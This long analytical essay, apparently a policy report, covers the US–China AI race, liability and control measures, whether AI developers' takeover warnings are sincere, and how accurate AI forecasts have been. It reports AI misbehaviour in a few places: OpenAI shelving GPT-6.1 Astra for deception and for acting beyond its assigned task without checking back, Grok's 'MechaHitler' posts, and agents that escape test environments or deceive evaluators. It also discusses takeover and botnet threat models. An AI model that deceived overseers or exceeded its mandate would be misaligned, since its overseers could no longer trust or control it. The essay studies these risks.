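Open models do worse on the private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Raschka's figure also covers only publicly available models, and American companies keep stronger ones in-house. The real lead is therefore probably longer than three months. The last row compares two sites, Huawei's in Inner Mongolia and SpaceX's in Tennessee, rather than two countries. Still, it fits Epoch AI's finding that China has abundant energy but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

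Opponents of a slowdown take the table to show that there is no time to spare, since a single 90-day waiting period would use up a three-month lead. Amodei sees room to slow down in similar figures, and would use export controls on chips to create more. If America's lead is *L* months, and its companies slow to a fraction *s* of their present speed while China's do not, the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months. At half speed, a three-month lead lasts six months and a nine-month lead lasts eighteen. That would give safety research some time, but would not allow an indefinite slowdown.

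Neither side can assume that China's speed is fixed. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls the story that "China will assuredly catch us" simplistic, because keeping up in the long run depends on earning enough revenue to pay for the next models. Huang counts chip export controls among the rules that hinder progress, according to Tom's Guide's *'People have a painted a doomer narrative'*. Parekh notes that he and Amodei have been on opposite sides over China and open models all year. On chips, Amodei takes the harder line towards China.

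Christiano replies that if China can steal a model's weights, an American lead protects nobody, and racing ahead only produces something more valuable to steal. He wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Erdil and Kokotajlo add that if superintelligence will eventually require a global treaty, America should stop antagonising China, because it will need China to sign.

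The China argument is also hard to reconcile with the view that AI is normal technology. If adoption takes decades, a lead of a few months in the laboratory matters little, and the country that puts AI to better use will gain more. The lead is decisive only if AI is about to improve very fast, as the developers warn. A politician who calls takeover science fiction and also says that a six-month slowdown would hand the future to China needs to explain why AI would improve fast enough for six months to matter that much, yet too slowly for takeover to be a real risk.

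### Liability, control and resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan still want governments to act. They want policymakers to state explicitly that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also favour spending on control over further spending on alignment. The money would go to research into controlling more capable agents, tools that put known methods into practice, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They call standards for how companies organise themselves "a key way to pace the frontier", which brings them closer to Amodei than their reputation suggests. McKee proposes standards of this sort, including a named person responsible for every consequential decision, a supervisor with authority to stop the system, and published figures comparing the time taken to build AI with the time taken to check it.

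Liability works best for moderate harms. A company facing large damages has a good reason to fix its sandboxes, and a court can judge what happened without predicting the future. But no company can pay out more than it owns, and the botnet Amodei describes might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Compulsory insurance would cover some of the shortfall. The threat of a lawsuit would not deter anyone from risking an event that left no working courts.

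Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to make resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, central. Against cyberattacks, this means faster software repairs, and hospital systems that can be restored after a breach. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar investment against biological risks and military AI, treating each as a specific danger. Resilience is useful whether an attack comes from a criminal or a rogue swarm, and paying for it doesn't require settling the argument about timelines. It offers less against the takeover Christiano fears, from which he thinks "it would be hard for humanity to recover". Hospitals and water companies also adopt new defences no faster than other technology, so resilience is limited by the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If attackers' agents improve in months, those organisations will need money and obligations well before the attacks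 arrive.

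## Do the companies' interests explain the warnings?

Jensen Huang suspects the developers of "ulterior reasons", while Yann LeCun calls Amodei deluded. People who distrust the warnings often make both accusations at once, although the two imply different behaviour. Someone who warns people for gain would stop once he no longer benefited, whereas someone who is deluded would continue even at his own expense. Both might say the same things, so it is more useful to look at what the executives and their staff did, especially when it cost them money.

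### Cheap talk and costly signals

Most of the warnings are what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for the speaker if they are false. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an expert who knows the facts and a decision-maker who can learn them only from what the expert says. In their example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, which here can stand for how serious the danger is. The decision-maker wants the response to match the danger. The expert wants a response that is stronger by a fixed amount, called the bias, and both sides know this.

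If the bias is zero, the expert reports the true number. If it is 0.1, nobody would believe an exact figure, because the expert would always want to add a little. The expert can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the expert would say "high" whatever the truth was, so the decision-maker would learn nothing. So a company with a moderate bias is more believable when it says that the danger is serious than when it says the danger is 6 to 12 months away.

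The direction of the bias matters too. An expert who wanted a response 0.1 *weaker* than the danger justified could credibly say whether the danger was above or below 0.7, and a warning from that expert would mean much more. Researchers studying lobbying mostly found AI companies seeking weak rules, and a company that wants weak rules speaks against its own interest when it warns of a takeover. Sacks assumes instead that Anthropic gains from alarm.

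A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not believe the claim behind it. The idea comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. A degree can reveal ability even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that studying is harder for less able people. Even a large sacrifice is therefore informative only if it is greater for someone who is pretending than for someone who is not. A company that expects a takeover should be more willing to give up six months of sales than one that dismisses the idea.

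The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence, such as a warning, supports the claim that the danger is real. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the danger is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if the danger is not. Suppose a legislator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. She believes executives would issue a warning 80% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because a warning might also bring them publicity or helpful laws. The ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33. Multiplying her odds by this ratio gives 4 to 27, so the warning raises her estimate from 10% to about 13%.

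Suppose a company does something expensive, which she would expect 30% of the time if the danger were real but only 5% of the time otherwise. The ratio is 6, so her odds become 6 to 9 and her 10% becomes 40%. The expensive act is less likely than the warning whether or not the danger is real, but it is much stronger evidence of danger. These percentages are invented, and people will disagree about the right ones, but they can at least argue about how often a company that saw no danger would have done the same thing, which is a definite question.

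### 1,171 signatures

The employees' statement of July 2026 opened with 1,171 signatures. If each signature were a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, ten would raise the legislator's probability from 10% to about 66%, and all 1,171 would make her more certain than is ever reasonable.

But the signatories' judgments are not independent, because they work for a handful of companies, read the same internal results, talk to each other every day and in many cases own shares in the same business. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) notes that Amodei signed, along with chief scientists and co-founders. An engineer who signs alongside her chief executive risks very little, and might have felt at greater risk if she had refused.

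Statisticians have a formula for averaging related opinions. If any two opinions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* of them carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,171 signatures are equivalent to about five independent opinions. The later total of 1,386 is also equivalent to about five, because under this formula adding similar people to an already large group provides almost no new information. Five independent warnings would raise the legislator's 10% to roughly 32%. This result depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody has measured (at 0.05 there would be about 20 independent opinions). But she should ask how the signatories formed their views, which she can't learn from the length of the list.

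### Before there were companies to protect

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the theories of capture, advertising and distraction all "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots.

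For evidence from people outside the companies, Alexander relies partly on a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and partly on well-known individuals. Some of these individuals are less independent than he suggests. He lists Paul Christiano among those who left OpenAI, but Christiano has since joined the board of its nonprofit. Alexander also writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, yet he says that Hinton left a job at Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. But Hinton's departure fits very badly with the theory that warnings serve an employer.

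Alexander's evidence about Amodei is better. A 62-page record dated 27 October 2013 covers a strategy discussion between Amodei, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and other people worried about AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. In July 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the company's safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped they could learn to cooperate.

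In the same year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. By Hedley's account, which Alexander takes from the New Yorker, Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley's proposal looks very much like the second and third steps of the plan that Amodei published in September 2026, so Amodei did not invent that plan to sell shares.

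This record makes Amodei look sincere, but it also makes his general warning less informative. Someone who worried about superintelligence in 2013, with almost no evidence about how such systems would behave, would probably be worried in 2026 whatever the evidence showed. The parts of his testimony that changed are therefore more useful. In September, for example, he came to support slowing down, citing the Hugging Face attack and the automation of research. A legislator can examine both without trusting him.

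### People who paid

Two former employees gave up money that an insincere person would presumably have kept. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions too when he left Anthropic, according to Alexander. Both men gained a large audience, and Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, but it is hard to believe that many people who saw no danger would have given up that much money in return.

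Kokotajlo's and Coxon's sacrifices are evidence of what they believe. They are much weaker evidence of what Amodei or Altman believes, since both kept their jobs and their shares. But Coxon worked at both companies and says that the people building AI mean what they say. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, as The Straits Times reported. He had no obvious reason to flatter these colleagues, since he was accusing them of gambling with everybody's lives.

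### Delays and withheld models

Companies can also give up revenue to act on their beliefs, by selling less or later. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because the technology was so new that the company was unsure how safe it was. In October 2026 he published a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's response to a row over a leaked draft bill.

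The best item on the list concerns the Mythos models. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said that Anthropic had them in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Before then, it let only a few cybersecurity partners use them for defence. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He also said that rivals sometimes win customers by pointing out how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are.

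Amodei chose these examples himself, and a list of the times when Anthropic put revenue first might be as long. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice, for reasons outsiders cannot easily see. The Mythos delay may be partly a case of the last kind. If customers used a company's new model to break into banks, the company would face lawsuits and angry politicians, and it could want better safeguards for that reason alone.

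OpenAI's main sacrifice is GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. According to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, Astra had shown what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

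Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI less than it might appear. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The main attraction of GPT-6.1 Astra was to be its ability to work without human help, and few businesses want to leave an AI unsupervised if it lies and exceeds its instructions. An executive who thought takeover was nonsense might well have cancelled it too. The decision is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI's leaders believe, although the test results are direct evidence that alignment is lagging.

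### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

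Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given how short the companies' leads are. But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and will start the run in January knowing more than they did in November.

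The company's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research has a larger effect. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI takes over that research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a version of the model Lifland used and estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scornful in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

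These estimates measure how much safer the delay makes the world, whereas the strength of a signal depends on how much the sender gives up, and a company can give up a lot without making the world safer. Here, though, both depend on the length of the delay. If Anthropic's capabilities slip by only a few days, it has probably lost little of its lead over OpenAI. The pause in releases and the transfer of staff seem to be larger sacrifices, since they affect sales and take experienced people away from building models.

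ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. If the stock market rewards caution, a company that doesn't believe its own warnings will be cautious too, so a delay no longer shows that a company believes them. But the shares may have risen because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic's AI had found ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic also could not have known in advance how investors would react.

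Some people doubted that there was any delay. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A reader called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Another reader replied that if the company were secretly racing ahead, someone would blow the whistle. Evaluators with access to Anthropic's training records could settle the matter, which is a good argument for giving evaluators that access.

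### What counts against the companies

The timing of Anthropic's share sale is evidence against the theory that the warnings were a sales campaign for the listing. Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, and Amodei had published his first pacing essay ten weeks earlier. If he had raised the alarm only to attract buyers, he would have had no reason to continue once they had paid. But 11 days after the listing, he published a longer essay asking for stricter laws, too late to affect the price Anthropic received. He and his colleagues still benefit if the shares rise, so the timing does not rule out a financial motive.

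Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to halt development is more troubling. A promise to stop is evidence of sincerity only if breaking it would hurt the company, and Anthropic was free to rewrite its own policy. It justified the change by pointing to less cautious rivals, but it already had rivals when it made the promise. By February its models had become far more capable (it obtained the first Mythos models that month), so keeping the promise was much closer to requiring a sacrifice.

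A sincere company could still have decided that the promise was a mistake. Amodei has more recently given an assurance that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe development. This is weaker than the earlier promise because it depends on what the company's leaders believe, and outsiders have no test they can apply.

Anthropic has also kept scaling. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Coxon and the campaigners for a halt find this hard to reconcile with a belief that AI might kill everyone. RogerDearnaley, another LessWrong reader, explained how the two can be consistent. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think the arrival of very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly, and 60% if a rival does. If they expect rivals to continue regardless, they would conclude that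 stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

A sincere company and a cynical one would therefore both keep building, so continued scaling reveals little about which kind a company is. But the argument depends on Anthropic's leaders being right that they would develop AI more safely than their competitors. The heads of every AI company could believe this of themselves, and most of them would have to be wrong. The belief is also very profitable. Leaders who are honest about the danger could still be swayed by self-interest into thinking that the best response is to keep running their company.

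OpenAI's treatment of its critics raises a different doubt. On 9 October it said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It gave no further details.

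The three researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The letter adds that the dismissals may have made colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

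Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is right. If OpenAI's is right, the episode concerns confidentiality and has little to do with the warnings. If the researchers' is right, OpenAI's leaders may be worried about AI and still put the company first when its interests conflict with that worry. Either way, employees have learned that speaking to outsiders can end a career, which weakens the argument that an insider would expose a false claim.

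### Honest people in an unusual sample

This evidence makes it hard to argue that the warnings are fabricated. Amodei's go back too far, and too many other people have made sacrifices to give theirs. The companies' interests better explain the remedies they propose than the fears they express, since Amodei and Altman favour responses that leave their own companies at the frontier. But sincere people can be wrong, and the way AI companies recruit is a reason to expect bias even in people who aren't lying.

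In his November essay, Amodei says many of the people Anthropic has hired joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. They presumably worried about AI before they joined. Suppose 50% of all AI researchers would be worried if the danger were real, and 20% if it were not. Learning that one researcher picked at random is worried would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.5, enough to raise the legislator's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 22%.

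Suppose a company is ten times as likely to hire a worried researcher as an unworried one. If the danger is real, about 91% of its staff will be worried. If it is not, about 71% still will be. The ratio of these two percentages is only 1.27, so a warning from one worried employee raises the legislator's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 12%. Although all the staff are honest, their warnings are slightly weaker evidence than the self-interested executive's.

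Applicants may also adapt to the company they want to join. Mowshowitz worries that candidates will cite Anthropic's safety practices because they know it helps at a company where cultural fit matters. Some of them may come to believe what they say. Samuel Marks has remarked that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority, and selection could also explain part of that pattern. Senior staff see more of the internal results, but many of them also joined early, when pay was less of a reason to choose the company.

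The bias can run in either direction. Coxon's departure removed a worried person from Anthropic, and if enough people like him leave, those who remain will be calmer than the evidence warrants. Coxon also thought that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger. If OpenAI recruits less heavily than Anthropic among people worried about AI, then alarm from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, may be more informative than alarm from Anthropic.

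The most informative evidence would come from people who joined a frontier company unworried and became worried because of what they saw there. The companies could look for such people fairly easily by asking each recruit on their first day to estimate the chance of an AI takeover, repeating the question every year, and publishing the results, including the answers of those who leave.

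## How good are the developers' forecasts?

People who sincerely fear a takeover may still be poor judges of when it could happen. The deadlines for some of their forecasts have now passed. A fair assessment should judge each forecast by its original wording and the latest date given, and prefer someone else's verdict to the forecaster's own. The same rule should apply to sceptics and outside forecasters. Assessments should also score forecasts of what AI will be able to do separately from forecasts of harm, because enough time has passed to settle many of the capability forecasts but very few of the forecasts of harm.

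### AI-written code

The best-documented forecast dates from March 2025. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that in "three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant software in general, the forecast was badly wrong, since Fortune (2026) reported the following January that AI was writing 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses.

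The more charitable reading of Amodei's forecast is that he meant only Anthropic's code. Seven months after the forecast, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a researcher who had talked to Anthropic employees estimated that AI wrote about half of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. Amodei had just told the software executive Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei answered "on many teams" and "not uniformly".

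Anthropic's later figures are hard to compare. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads its coding agent Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, Fortune reported. At about the same time, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* gave 70% to 90% for code written with the agent's assistance. In May, 14 months after the forecast, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, still gives "over 80%" from the company's October report. The share presumably did not fall after January, so the figures measure different things. None of the figures for merged code shows that the share has reached 90%.

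Redwood Research takes "three to six months" to imply about a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months. Someone who gives such odds should be wrong about one time in three, so this miss alone isn't damning. Redwood Research was more troubled that Amodei did not plainly admit the miss, and it advises trusting Anthropic's precise written claims over its executives' remarks. The September botnet warning falls between these two kinds of claim, because Amodei put it in a considered essay but worded it about as loosely as his remark on code.

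In the same answer, he correctly predicted that programmers would go on specifying what they wanted and making the main design decisions. According to Zhou, Anthropic's staff now spend more of their time writing instructions and reviewing results, and its agents spend 80% of the time waiting for a human reply.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an imaginary company fully automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, the AIs kill everyone.

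The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it divided actual progress by predicted progress, so 100% would mean on schedule. The overall result was roughly 65%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the project preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 concern computing power. It also had to choose a baseline for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress was at 104% of the pace in the project's own model, but only 66% of the pace in an erroneous graph it had published.

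The least accurate forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The leading company's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The authors also expected the leader to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they now estimate the lead at two months at most.

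At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both have since moved their dates earlier again, and Kokotajlo is back to expecting superintelligence in 2027. Revising forecasts as evidence arrives is sensible, but a date that can move by two years and back within 18 months gives legislators only a rough guide.

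Kokotajlo does have an older record, a forecast he wrote in 2021 of the years to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he is not an independent judge.

### People who expected too little

Sceptics' forecasts are harder to score because they seldom include dates. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a machine trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, even if it were a "GPT-5000". By 2023 GPT-4 could reason about such things, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

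Forecasters who give numerical probabilities have made similar mistakes. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to the organisers' 2025 review, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved that score in July 2025.

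Even people who expected rapid progress sometimes underestimated it. Epoch AI scored 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and its posts on X, on their forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for two of five benchmarks, too high for one and too low for the other two. They did worst on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, and on the combined revenue of three AI companies, which was nearly double their forecast. Those who expected AI to outdo people at everything by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of test results is evidently not enough to determine which group's timeline is right.

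The most recent case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May, its panel forecast the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best model at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluators at METR announced a result of 3.1 hours.

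### The capability forecasts together

Altman's best-known date was a target for OpenAI to work towards, and he warned that the company might "totally fail" to meet it. In October 2025 he said OpenAI aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI declared success on time, by its own metrics. It defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". That standard is relatively easy to meet, since much of the difficulty of research lies in defining the task. OpenAI's next target, an automated researcher that sets its own questions, is due by March 2028 and will be harder to meet through a lenient definition.

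The table covers these forecasts and several others. The evidence on Musk's two dates is that in spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected a less demanding milestone to be decades away.

| Forecast | Latest date | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020: AI "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 | Missed: expected too soon | Forecasting Research Institute |
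| Musk, April 2024: AI "smarter than the smartest human", "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Missed: expected too soon | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed: expected too soon | Redwood Research |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed, though he said "may" | The Next Web |
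| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open | |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Missed: 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: leading company's revenue at $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | Met: about $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
| Altman, October 2025: "an automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own metrics | Kahn |
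| Amodei, January 2026: AI does most or all of software engineers' work | January 2027 | Open | |
| LeCun, January 2022: text alone will never teach a machine simple physics | None | Wrong: expected too little | Aschenbrenner |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold | End of 2025 | It happened | Organisers' review |
| 421 forecasters: 62% on Cybench | End of 2025 | Too low: 82% | Epoch AI |
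| 421 forecasters: $16 billion combined revenue | End of 2025 | Too low: $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Panel of experts, spring 2026: 3.4-hour tasks | End of 2026 | Open, but nearly reached by 8 May | Forecasting Research Institute |

The developers' misses all came from expecting too much too soon, while the outsiders' came mostly from expecting too little. These misses are not a random sample, since people remember bold predictions that failed and developments that nobody predicted. One outside forecaster, the annual State of AI Report, has a more systematic record. It has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It would help if the frontier companies published a similar record.

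Legislators have often heard Anthropic's date for powerful AI. The company gave it in a submission to the White House, which described such systems as matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. In the same month Amodei, its chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that this would take two, three, "maybe" four years, and that he was 70% or 80% confident. Anthropic's official date was therefore at or before the early end of his range. The forecast he made in June 2026, which implied mid-2027 to mid-2028, fits that range and makes the official date look too early.

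Amodei told Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That is a respectable margin for a trend he has followed since 2019, but it is longer than the window in his September warning. If progress towards the swarm capability he described is 65% as fast as he expects, his 6 to 12 months become about 9 to 18, ending in March 2028. Even if it slips as badly as the code forecast, which by May had run to more than twice its outer limit, the window extends to about the start of 2029, which is still a short timeline.

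### Forecasts of harm

Far fewer forecasts of harm have reached their predicted dates. The table lists two warnings and two reassurances. People who fear takeover made one of the warnings and one of the reassurances, and sceptics made the other reassurance.

| Forecast | Latest date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, November 2014: "something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", ten at most | November 2024 | Nothing on the scale he seemed to mean |
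| OpenAI, February 2019: the full GPT-2 model is too open to "malicious applications" to release | None | OpenAI released it that November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse" |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: no more unprompted incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023–24 | End of 2025 | Doubtful, by its authors' own grading |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025: AI companies will take basic precautions | None | Too confident, as they conceded after the Hugging Face attack |

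GPT-2, which Amodei helped to develop, wrote passable paragraphs of text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and abuse, and critics still cite the episode as a false alarm. The warning was about misuse, had no date or probability, and was wrong about the immediate harm from that model. OpenAI was early about the capability, though, since later models made cheap synthetic text commonplace.

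The doubt about the reassuring prediction in *AI 2027* concerns Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts in July 2025. The forecasters could not decide how far users had provoked it. The case is small, but it may show that people known for alarming forecasts expected AI to behave better than it did.

Four cases are too few to show who is good at forecasting harm, and a good record of forecasting capabilities doesn't show it either. Capability forecasters can extrapolate from a trend, because more computing power has produced more able models for years. There is no comparable trend for whether a model will try to seize power, or whether its developers will stop it. The chance of a takeover by a given date is the product of three probabilities: that AI is capable of it by then, that a capable AI tries, and that the attempt succeeds.

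Suppose two people agree that AI will be capable with 90% probability. One thinks it would try to take over 10% of the time and succeed in 20% of those cases, which makes the risk 1.8%. The other puts both figures at 50%, which makes it 22.5%. Their risk estimates differ more than twelvefold, although they agree about capabilities. Raising a shared capability estimate from 60% to 90% would increase each person's risk estimate by only half. People also separate these judgments in practice. The Redwood Research post describes Amodei's predictions as too aggressive, but still gives about a 20% chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years.

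Waiting for a takeover forecast to resolve is also a very slow way to learn. The lower limit of Evan Hubinger's estimate is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Suppose Jensen Huang's estimate of 0% covers the same ten years, and a legislator thinks each man equally likely to be right. She can learn only from a decade without catastrophe, since nobody would survive the alternative. Such a decade is certain if Huang is right and 90% likely if Hubinger is, so it should lower her confidence in Hubinger only from 50% to about 47%.

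Forecasts of smaller events could be checked sooner. Redwood Research asks Anthropic for predictions with clear criteria about the next 3 to 12 months, such as which engineering tasks AI will do unaided. The companies could also forecast how often their agents will break out of a test environment or deceive an evaluator in the coming year, and then publish the actual count. A company that repeatedly got these right would have earned some trust in its forecasts of whether capable AI will cause harm.

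### What people outside the companies expect

The developers' dates sound extremely early compared with those from surveys of experts, many of which fall around the middle of the century. Much of this gap exists because the two sets of dates are for different milestones.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The answers were 69 years apart, even though the two questions sound nearly the same.

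| Milestone | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Machines could fully automate every occupation | The same survey | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 421 forecasters of 2025 events | Half expected it by 2030 |
| AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel, spring 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
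| The same | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI is able to make a Nobel-level discovery | Anthropic staff, August 2026 | 91% said by 2030 |
| The same | US adults, August 2026 | 39% said by 2030 |

The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's study were asked about nearly the same milestone as the 2023 researchers, but half of them expected it about 17 years sooner. This seems to be a real disagreement, though most of the forecasters had no more than five years' experience in AI, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The researchers and the superforecasters both gave the date 2047, but they agree on little else, because the researchers were forecasting machines that could also do plumbing and surgery.

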